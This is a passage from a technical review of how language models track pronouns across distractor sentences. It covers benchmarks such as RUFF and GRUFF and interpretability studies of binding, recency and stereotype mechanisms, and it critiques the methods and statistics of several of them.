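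The overall figures probably understate how much a distractor lowers the best models' accuracy. Some models found possessives very hard when a distractor was present, but few of those texts seem to have tested possessives. The published percentages fit 500 texts in each condition, with 180 subject forms, 170 object forms and 150 possessives without a distractor, and 240, 240 and 20 with one. Qwen2.5-72B got 88% of possessives right without a distractor but 3 of 20 (15%) with one.

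If the three forms are given the same weights in both conditions, Qwen2.5-72B's score with a distractor falls from 82% to about 64%, Gemma-2-9B's from 80% to 67%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 49% to 44%. This correction is imprecise because there are only twenty possessives. But even if Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on possessives were at the top of its 95% interval, its corrected score would be only about 70%.

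The strongest models lost almost no accuracy on subject forms. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B got all 240 right with a distractor present, so their entire decline came from the other forms. These two models would have appeared perfectly robust on a test limited to *he*, *she* and *they* as subjects. It is unclear why a distractor lowers accuracy so much more on object forms. RUFF uses separate introductions and final sentences for each form, so the cause could be the grammar or just the wording of those sentences.

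Scores by pronoun also show a weakness in how the 2024 method sorts errors. When OLMo-2-7B was given only the final sentence, it chose *she* for nearly every occupation. With a distractor present, it got 98.8% of the *he* items right, 33.3% of the *she* items and 4.9% of the *they* items. A model that repeated the last pronoun would get none of the *he* items right, and one that repeated its answer to the final sentence alone would do best on *she*. OLMo-2-7B seems to prefer *he* once the text contains an introduction, so the 2024 method would not classify its usual error as bias. Texts with the same introduction and distractor that never reveal the worker's pronoun would give a better estimate of a model's default.

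No one seems to have published distractor results for a model released in 2026. The RUFF paper left out models available only through a company's servers, to keep its test texts out of later training data. This also excluded most of the strongest systems. The closest evidence comes from Gautam's 2025 tests of distilled reasoning models, where accuracy mostly stayed just above 50% with one distractor. Current frontier models may well do much better.

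### Texts in which the first pronoun is wrong

The first pronoun in a RUFF text is always the right answer. A model could learn this pattern, so Gautam and colleagues ask others not to train models on RUFF or use its texts as worked examples in a prompt. The models in their study saw no examples, but a model might favour the start of a text for other reasons. This matters most for the best results, because MosaicBERT's 87% with five distractors could come from tracking the accountant well or from favouring the first pronoun.

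In texts with two or more distractors, the partner's pronoun occurs at least twice and the worker's only once, so a model can also get a perfect score by choosing the rarer pronoun. A second sentence about the worker would remove this clue.

Four versions of each text are enough to make the rules based on position fail. In the table, the technician goes by *they* and the customer by *she*. The last column is for a model that always gives the technician's pronoun, regardless of whom the last sentence is about.

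| Who comes first | Whom the blank refers to | Right answer | First pronoun | Last pronoun | Technician's pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Technician | they | they | she | they |
| Customer | Technician | they | she | they | they |
| Technician | Customer | she | they | she | they |
| Customer | Customer | she | she | they | they |

RUFF contains only the version in the first row. Adding the second row exposes the first-pronoun and last-pronoun rules, since each gets one of the two texts wrong. The last two rows catch a model that always gives the technician's pronoun. Over all four versions, each rule scores 50%, and so does a fixed preference for *they* or *she*. A tester can choose to give credit only when a model gets all four versions right, as with twin sentences in Winograd tests. None of the rules passes under that scoring, and choosing between the two pronouns at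 random passes one group in 16 on average.

The first two rows need no new writing, because they only reorder existing sentences. Trinley and colleagues made small sets of 100 such texts each to study how their models work internally. The other two rows need final sentences that clearly refer to the customer, such as "The technician told the customer that ___ could pay in cash".

A model can also get all four versions right by finding the earlier "technician" and copying the pronoun that comes after it, because the final sentence repeats the noun from the opening word for word. This rule is much closer to tracking than repeating the last pronoun is, but it would fail on an opening like "The technician who visited the customer at her house had skipped his lunch", where the first pronoun after *technician* refers to the customer. Trinley and colleagues likewise expect that more adversarial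 texts could break a link formed in this way.

### German, where the noun already gives the answer

A German noun like *die Tierärztin* already requires the pronoun *sie*, so a distractor should reduce accuracy less than in English. Mewes and colleagues tested this with GRUFF, whose items have the same structure as RUFF's: an introduction, zero to five distractors and a final sentence with a blank.

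GRUFF uses the same 60 pairs of people, with masculine, feminine and two kinds of gender-neutral nouns, and the pronouns *er*, *sie*, *xier* and *en*. It covers four grammatical cases, which makes 240 final sentences. The researchers translated 111 of these from RUFF and wrote the other 129, because a translated sentence often sounded unnatural or no longer tested the right thing. The full set has over seven million texts, and the researchers drew three samples of 2,880 from it for each number of distractors.

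Distractors still greatly reduced the seven models' accuracy. Averaged over texts with zero to five distractors, accuracy was 66.5% for *er* and 63.2% for *sie*, whereas the same models had been nearly perfect on these two pronouns when given only the last sentence. That sentence contained both the blank and the information needed to fill it, so losing information from the introduction can't by itself explain these errors.

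Most of the errors repeated the distractor's pronoun. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, the share was 72% with one distractor and 84% with five. In left-to-right models, this share rose with the number of distractors, as it did in English. In three of the four models that read in both directions, it peaked at two distractors instead of one. Mewes and colleagues attribute this to the extra gender marking, which they suggest is a strong enough signal to outweigh one distractor but not two.

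Accuracy for the neopronoun *xier* was between 61% and 67%, depending on which gender-neutral noun form it went with, but accuracy for the neopronoun *en* was about 23% with either form. The researchers suspect that *en* scored low because the same letters begin many German words and end many verbs. The low score may therefore reflect how the model splits words into tokens more than any failure to keep track of the person.

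Mewes and colleagues conclude that gender marking makes pronoun fidelity better and more robust in German than in English. The comparison is indirect, because none of the seven models they tested was in the English study. Running one multilingual model on matched English and German texts would be a more convincing test.

### An earlier pronoun that carries no information

In RUFF and GRUFF, the text contains the answer, and the distractor competes with it. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) removed the answer and left only the other person's pronoun. They used 360 sentences about a worker and another person, each with one blank that clearly refers to one of the two. In one, a technician tells a customer that BLANK could pay in cash. Nothing reveals the customer's gender, and the model has to choose between *he* and *she*.

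The researchers then put a related sentence in front, such as "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair." Here *she* refers to the technician and gives no information about the customer. Another version uses *he* for the technician, and two control versions open with an unrelated remark such as "The sky is blue." The researchers collected at least 200 answers per sentence in each setting from five open-weight models with about 8 to 22 billion parameters, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Half the prompts listed the masculine pronoun first, and half listed the feminine one first.

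Neither choice is wrong, so accuracy doesn't apply here, and the relevant measure is whether the answers shift when the technician's pronoun changes. All five models shifted towards repeating that pronoun, and *she* had a larger effect than *he*. The unrelated remarks had a smaller effect than the pronouns in every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

The extra sentence also made the models' stereotypes harder to detect. Kumar and colleagues compared the answers with survey ratings of how feminine people consider each role, which were available for 279 of the 360 sentences. The answers of four of the five models correlated with the ratings when there was no opening sentence, but only Llama's did when there was one, and only if the earlier pronoun was masculine. This is another reason to doubt that a model's answer to an isolated sentence is its default in a longer text.

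Simple repetition might explain all of this, so the researchers looked for a dependence that repetition could not produce. Each pair of sentences has one blank for the technician and one for the customer, and either sentence can come first. Count a feminine pronoun as +1 and a masculine one as −1. Let a₁ and a₂ be the technician's average in the two orders, b₁ and b₂ the customer's, and m₁ and m₂ the average product of the two pronouns, which is high when they tend to match. The measure is

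ΔC = |m₁ − m₂| − |a₁ − a₂| − |b₁ − b₂|

If a model repeats the earlier pronoun equally often in both orders, m₁ equals m₂ and ΔC cannot be positive. Kumar and colleagues report a positive ΔC for 19% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 52% (Phi-4) of the 180 pairs, and conclude that in these cases the dependence on the other person's pronoun is irreducible.

These percentages are hard to rely on, and the simple shift in the answers is much stronger evidence. The paper's appendix defines m as the product of the two averages, a × b. Because the averages lie between −1 and 1, |a₁b₁ − a₂b₂| cannot exceed |a₁ − a₂| + |b₁ − b₂|, so ΔC is never positive under this definition. The published figures must come from some other calculation, perhaps one with conditional probabilities. They also depend on the order of the options. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs were positive when the masculine pronoun was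 listed first, compared with 3% when the feminine one was.

The cause of the shift is less certain. When Kumar and colleagues asked the models which of the two people the blank referred to, the models were right only 45% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If a model links the blank to the technician, it has good reason to repeat the technician's pronoun, and its mistake is in identifying the person. Looking only at answers where the model had identified the right person would show how much of the shift remains.

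The researchers acknowledge that there is no human comparison either. People might also respond to the first pronoun, for instance by choosing *he* for the customer to make the two people easier to tell apart. The human result for RUFF, by contrast, is clear.

### Distance or competition

Each distractor in RUFF adds a competing pronoun and also puts more words between the introduction and the blank. The breakdown of errors suggests that the competing pronoun causes most of the harm in left-to-right models. The weak effect of "The sky is blue" in most of Kumar and colleagues' models also suggests that the pronoun matters more than the distance. But RUFF has no texts with neutral filler, so it can't measure the effect of distance alone.

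Psychologists have long studied the two factors separately in human readers. Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, gave the texts from some of those studies to five models, the largest of which had 24 billion parameters. Most of the anaphors were noun phrases rather than pronouns. In one story a mechanic kicks a metal chair, and a much later sentence mentions "the metal furniture". The researchers measured surprisal, the −log₂ of the probability a model gives a word. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. People usually read words with higher surprisal more slowly. The researchers also asked each model a question about the antecedent and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, another model, mark the answers.

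They ran three experiments, each with four versions of every text:

| What varied | Texts | Models whose surprisal followed the full human pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences between antecedent and anaphor (about 6 or 15), and whether the title drew attention to the antecedent | 16 | 4 of 5 |
| Distance in space and time within the story, such as a drive of 10 minutes or 2 hours | 19 | 2 of 5 |
| How typical the antecedent is of its category, and whether a typical rival such as a desk also appears | 19 | 0 of 5 |

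Distance in the text therefore affected the models much as it affects people, but a rival from the same category had little of the expected effect. Only GPT-2 XL, the oldest and smallest model, showed higher surprisal when the rival was typical, and the answers to the questions showed weak effects or none. Zhang and colleagues did no significance tests because they had so few texts, and they describe the patterns as informal trends.

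This looks like the opposite of RUFF, where the rival seems to matter more than the distance. The difference may come from how the two tests measure confusion. In Zhang and colleagues' texts, a desk is also furniture, so mentioning one may make the word *furniture* more likely later. That would lower the word's surprisal and cancel out any increase caused by confusion about which piece the text means. In RUFF, the rival's pronoun is one of the possible answers, so confusion shows up directly as an error.

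A version of RUFF with three kinds of added sentence would separate the effect of distance on pronoun accuracy from that of a competing pronoun. The first kind would mention no people ("The weather had been mild all week"), the second would mention the taxpayer without a pronoun, and the third would be the current distractor, which contains the competing pronoun. All three should have about the same number of tokens. If accuracy fell only with the third, the competing pronoun would be the cause. If it fell with the first, distance alone would be enough to make the model get the accountant's pronoun wrong.

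## Looking inside the model for the link between pronoun and antecedent

Testers can reorder the sentences of a RUFF text to catch models that repeat the first pronoun, but some other rule may still fit all of a model's answers. A forced choice also records only which pronoun the model chose, so the score doesn't show how close the model came to choosing the customer's *she*.

The numbers a model computes while it processes a text may provide more direct evidence. A transformer, the type of network behind BERT, GPT-2 and the newer models, represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its state. Each layer updates these states, partly through attention heads, which copy information from one token's state to another's. Anyone with an open-weight model can record and change these states.

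### Information that is present and information that is used

The simplest way to study a model's internal state is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from it, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the state contains that information, but the model may not use it.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested for use as well. They took BERT and the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, masked each verb, and trained linear probes to read grammatical number. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state r, and its weights form a vector θ. To erase what a probe had found, they removed the part of the state that lies along θ:

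r′ = r − (θ · r / θ · θ) θ

They then trained another probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict grammatical number. If BERT relies on the erased directions, it should make agreement errors.

Erasing the noun directions from the subject's state caused BERT to make errors, but erasing the verb directions from the same state did not. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could predict number almost perfectly. Erasing its directions from the masked verb's state had little effect on BERT's answers, so BERT hardly used that information at that point in the sentence.

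Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention between words over a range of layers. Accuracy fell by about 10% when the masked verb could not attend to its subject, and by up to 40% when no word could attend to the subject. Much of the information about the subject therefore reached the verb through other words.

### Copying a state from one text into another

Erasing a direction shows that the model depends on something in the state. An interchange intervention, which copies a state from one text into another, can show what that something is.

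1. Ask the model to fill the blank in a base text: "The technician was hungry because they had skipped lunch. The customer was tired because she had slept badly. The technician said that ___ had finished the repair." Suppose it answers *they*.
2. Ask the same about a source text in which the technician goes by *he*. Save the state of the prompt's last token at one layer.
3. Run the base text again, but replace the state at the same place with the saved one.
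4. Let the remaining layers finish as usual, and compare the answers.

If the answer changes from *they* to *he*, something in the copied state determines the pronoun. The state may hold the pronoun itself, a position in the text ("the second person"), or a noun whose pronoun the model has yet to look up. The table shows how two source texts could distinguish these possibilities. In both, the customer comes first, the technician second, and the person in question goes by *he*.

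| Whom the blank refers to in the source text | State holds the pronoun | State holds the position | State holds the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | he | they | she |
| Technician | he | she | they |

Here the answer *they* is unchanged. One source text is not enough, because the answer could also stay the same if the copied state had no influence.

### Agreement and Winograd sentences

Agreement is a simpler case because the verb has only two forms to choose from. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, studied five sizes of GPT-2 and two other transformers on template sentences. They divided the probability of the wrong verb form by that of the right one, then changed the subject from singular to plural or back and computed the ratio again for the same two forms:

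total effect = (ratio after the change / ratio before) − 1

If the ratio goes from 0.02 to 50 (invented figures), the total effect is 2,499. Next, the researchers left the sentence unchanged and set a single neuron, which is one number inside the network, to the value it would have had with the other subject. The resulting relative change in the ratio is that neuron's indirect effect.

When the verb directly followed the subject, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000. With random weights, they were close to zero. The indirect effects of the most influential neurons kept growing towards the last layers when subject and verb were adjacent, but peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the end when even one adverb came between them.

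Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, which an accuracy score could not have revealed. They found the same split in Transformer-XL but not in XLNet, which trains on many word orders. They infer the mechanisms from the shape of curves that plot neurons' effects on agreement across the model's layers. Their method changes one neuron at a time, so it can't show how neurons work together.

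The route can also depend on the type of clue. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023), Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues exchanged states between Winograd twins in the largest ALBERT model. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", changing *successful* to *available* changes the antecedent from Paul to George. Copying the state of the changed word at an early layer switched the model's choice. At later layers, copying the states at other positions, including those of the names and the pronoun, had more effect.

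A control version began "They tried to call George" and ended in *weren't* or *wasn't*, so the verb's number alone determined the answer. In this version, the influence passed much more directly from the verb to the pronoun's position. Swapping states between sentences that differed only by a synonym, such as *accessible* for *available*, had no significant effect. The analysis covers only the pairs where ALBERT got both sentences right, apparently 58 of the 200.

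### Attaching an attribute to a person or thing

Pronoun fidelity requires a model to attach a pronoun to a person and retrieve the pronoun later. Researchers call the first step binding and have mostly studied it with attributes other than pronouns.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B lists such as "The apple is in Box F", with seven boxes, and asked what one of them contained. The model was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. They found 72 attention heads that were enough to keep accuracy at 66% when the output of each remaining head was replaced with its average. Accuracy fell to zero when they kept random groups of 72 heads instead.

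Copying these heads' outputs from a source text into a base text showed that many of them carried a position. If the source text asked about the third box, the model answered with the third object in the base text, whatever the box's label. Another group of heads then retrieved the object. In three versions of the model that had received further training, the same 72 heads recovered 88% to 97% of each version's accuracy.

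Position was unreliable in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families on lists of up to 20 pairs such as "Ann loves ale". In the detailed results for the smallest Gemma model, position determined the answer for the first and last pairs but explained only about 20% of the answers for pairs in the middle. For those pairs, the model relied more on finding the pair that contained the word in the question, or on a direct pointer to the answer.

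To distinguish a pointer from the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source texts whose answer, for example *cod*, did not occur in the base text. Copying the state at the layer they were studying did not make the model answer *cod*, but copying it one layer later did. The earlier state must have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base text.

Testing whether a model loses track of a person mentioned between two others requires a text with at least three people, and a RUFF text with one distractor has only two.

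The newest study, *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026), concerns pronoun number. The researchers compared how likely *them* and a singular pronoun were after "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". They also used a version that replaces the sister with a bike, which makes *them* less suitable. They then looked for attention heads whose output, when copied from the bike version into the original, made *them* less likely.

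Dang and colleagues describe three groups of attention heads. One links pronouns to earlier mentions, such as *he* to *John*, another combines *Mary* and *her sister* into a plural, and a third selects the pronoun. The first group comes closest to the link that fidelity tests are meant to measure. The description of these roles draws on which words each head attends to, but attention alone doesn't show what a head contributes to the answer.

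### Three mechanisms for pronoun fidelity

Trinley and colleagues applied these methods to RUFF, testing three candidate mechanisms: binding, recency and stereotype. Under binding, the model retrieves the technician together with the pronoun the text used for that person. Under recency, it repeats the latest pronoun, and under stereotype, it chooses a pronoun based on the occupation. The researchers determined each model's stereotypes from its answers when given only the final sentence.

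A whole state contains much more than a pronoun, so they copied only part of it. Their method, Distributed Alignment Search, learns a rotation of the axes along which the state is measured, so that the relevant information lies along as few axes as possible. They copied only the values on those axes from the source run to the base run. The version they used also learns how many axes to copy. Intervention accuracy is the share of texts in which the answer after copying matches what the mechanism predicts.

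They built three sets of 14,400 text pairs, each meant to separate one mechanism from the other two. The table follows their published examples, in which the stereotypical pronoun for the technician is *he*.

| Mechanism separated | Base text: technician, customer | Source text: technician | Binding predicts | Recency predicts | Stereotype predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | they, she | she | she | she | he |
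| Recency | they, she | he | he | she | he |
| Binding | they, he | she | she | he | he |

The next table gives intervention accuracies for the six models used to train the method. The first figure comes from an initial search on mixed texts, and the second from the set that isolates the mechanism. Random answers would match a third of the time.

| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
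| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 → 0.75 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.74 → 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.89 | 0.60 → 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.94 → 0.75 | 0.64 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.78 | 0.76 → 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 → 0.52 | 1.00 → 0.70 | 0.90 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.93 | 0.76 → 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.95 |

No mechanism is strongest in every model. Gemma's perfect scores in the first search are less impressive than they look, because two mechanisms often predict the same pronoun in the mixed texts.

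The researchers also tested the axes learned for each mechanism on the sets built for the others. The recency axes behaved differently from the rest. In Gemma-2-9B, they scored 0.99 on the recency set and 0.00 on the stereotype set. The binding and stereotype axes mostly did well or badly on the same sets, and the researchers acknowledge that these two overlap. This is good evidence that recency is a separate mechanism, but there is little evidence that binding and stereotype are separate from each other.

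The source texts in the published examples are also a problem, because they mention only the technician and so contain a single pronoun. When the answer changes to the source technician's *she*, the copied values may hold just the pronoun, with no link to the technician. The recency predictions apparently refer to the customer in the base text, so a model that already answered with the customer's *she* would match them without any copying. A baseline with nothing copied would show how often this happens.

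### Does binding contribute little?

To see how the mechanisms combine, Trinley and colleagues fitted a formula to all ten of their models. Let g, r and s be the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict. Each candidate pronoun a gets the score

score(a) = w_G × [a = g] + w_R(r) × [a = r] + w_S(s) × [a = s]

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Exponentiating the three scores and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. The researchers compared these with the model's own probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon similarity:

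similarity = 1 − [H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2]

P and Q are the two probability distributions, M is their average, and H is the entropy, −∑ p log₂ p. The score ranges from 0 for distributions with no overlap to 1 for identical distributions.

The full mixture scored between 0.915 (Qwen2.5-7B) and 0.995 (OLMo-2-1B). Leaving out binding changed the score by at most 0.024, and by less than 0.01 in eight of the ten models. Leaving out both recency and stereotype usually lowered the score the most, to 0.700 for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers conclude that recency and stereotype provide most of the signal, while binding contributes little and can add noise.

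The accuracies on texts with one distractor contradict this for the best models. Recency is always wrong on those texts and stereotype is right about a third of the time, so a model that always followed one or the other could score at most about 33%. Avoiding the customer's pronoun could raise its score, but the two remaining pronouns are equally likely for every occupation in a balanced test, so no rule based on these two clues can be expected to score above 50%.

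Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-72B scored 74% to 82%, or about 64% to 74% after the correction for grammatical forms. These three must therefore have used the technician's own pronoun in some way. That doesn't prove binding, since repeating the first pronoun would also give the right answer. The researchers' conclusion is more plausible for the six models that scored 43% to 52%.

The similarity measure can hide a failure like this. Suppose a model gives *he*, *she* and *they* probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the mixture predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The model favours *he* and the mixture favours *she*, but their similarity is 0.96. A mixture that gave all three pronouns equal probability would score even higher, about 0.98. A similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 therefore doesn't mean that the mixture predicts 91% to 99.5% of a model's answers, although the paper describes it as accounting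 for that share of behaviour.

A baseline of equal probabilities would have helped. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported that their own mixture scored about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for such a baseline. They had 20 options, and equal probabilities can score much higher with three. When the model is completely certain of one answer, they score 0.15 with 20 options but 0.54 with three.

The comparison also puts binding at a disadvantage by giving it one weight, while recency and stereotype get three each. In two of the three published examples, the base text's three predictions are all different, so the recency and stereotype pronouns are enough to identify the third. Negative weights on those two would favour the right pronoun without a binding term. The researchers also fitted the formula to runs in which they had replaced the entire state at one point with a state from the source text, so the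 fit doesn't show how well the formula describes the models' ordinary answers.

The claim that binding adds noise depends mainly on OLMo-2-13B, where removing binding from the full mixture raised the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. Binding alone also scored higher than the full mixture, at 0.959. But the formula without binding is the full formula with w_G = 0, so a well-fitted full mixture can't do worse than it on the data used for fitting. The full mixture's lower score could be due to poor fitting or to scoring on texts other than those used for fitting.

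A more informative test would run the models on ordinary texts not used in the fitting and count how often the mixture's most probable pronoun matches the model's answer, with and without binding.

### Removing attention heads

Trinley and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that produce the pronoun. They distinguish two routes. One copies the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, which would support both binding and stereotype. The other repeats a pronoun simply as a word, which would support recency. For each route, they ranked the heads on 50 pairs of texts, then removed the top-ranked heads by setting their outputs to zero on 50 new texts. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives accuracy before and after removal, with the change from random removal in brackets.

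| Model | Unit-copying heads removed | Accuracy | Word-copying heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 (−0.04) | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 (−0.04) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 (−0.07) | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 (−0.22) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 (0.00) | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 (−0.01) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 (0.00) | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 (0.00) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 (−0.02) | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 (−0.03) |
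| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 (−0.07) | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 (−0.05) |

In three models, removing 11 to 29 unit-copying heads destroyed most of the accuracy on these texts, while removing random heads had almost no effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, removing the targeted heads had no more effect than removing random ones. The gains for Llama and Qwen in the last column led the researchers to conclude that the two routes compete.

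The way they chose the heads makes it doubtful that these are the two routes. For the unit-copying search, they copied each head's output from a text with the technician first into one with the customer first, and looked for heads that made the technician's pronoun more likely. A head that always identified the technician would produce the same output in both orders, so copying it would change nothing. The search would instead give a high score to a head that favours the first pronoun.

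The word-copying search, as the paper describes it, has the same bias. The customer comes first in the text that supplies the output, and the researchers looked for cases where the customer's pronoun became more likely. If the search found heads that favour the first pronoun, removing them should help on texts where the first pronoun is wrong, as it did in Qwen and Llama. A cleaner search would keep the order fixed and change only the technician's pronoun.

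The texts also seem unusually easy. Before any removal, the six models scored 80% to 100% on the set with the technician first, but 43% to 80% on the larger one-distractor test.

### Few pronouns, fixed sentences and several circuits

Trinley and colleagues used only *he*, *she* and *they*. A text can therefore be set up so that three mechanisms would each produce a different pronoun, but no pronoun is left to identify a fourth. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some other single mechanism might explain the answers equally well.

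Their texts are also short and built from templates, and the axes they found might depend on the repeated word *technician*. Replacing the second *technician* with a name given earlier would test this. Longer and more varied text can change which mechanism a model relies on. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences, their results held over a tenfold increase in length, but the models relied less on looking up the word in the question when still more filler was added.

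Finding one set of components that does a task does not rule out others. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits, small sets of connections that can do a task with all other connections set to zero. One task was to name the recipient in sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the bag to ___" (an invented example). After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits were right every time, and each had under 4% of the model's connections. Together they used 2,351 different connections, of which 96 were in both circuits.

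Chen and colleagues found the same for two sets labelled AGA and ANA, which appear to be BLiMP's tests of gender and number agreement in reflexives. Each set had two circuits that were between 91% and 98% accurate but overlapped by about 6% or less. Among 20 circuits for each set, all 20 shared only 15 connections for AGA and 10 for ANA.

If accuracy falls when a head is removed, the head therefore matters in that model on those texts, but the model may have other ways to find the pronoun. Trinley and colleagues cite this work as a reason to prefer learned axes to circuits, but learned axes may not be unique either. Training the method several times from different random starting points and comparing the resulting axes would show how far they can be trusted.
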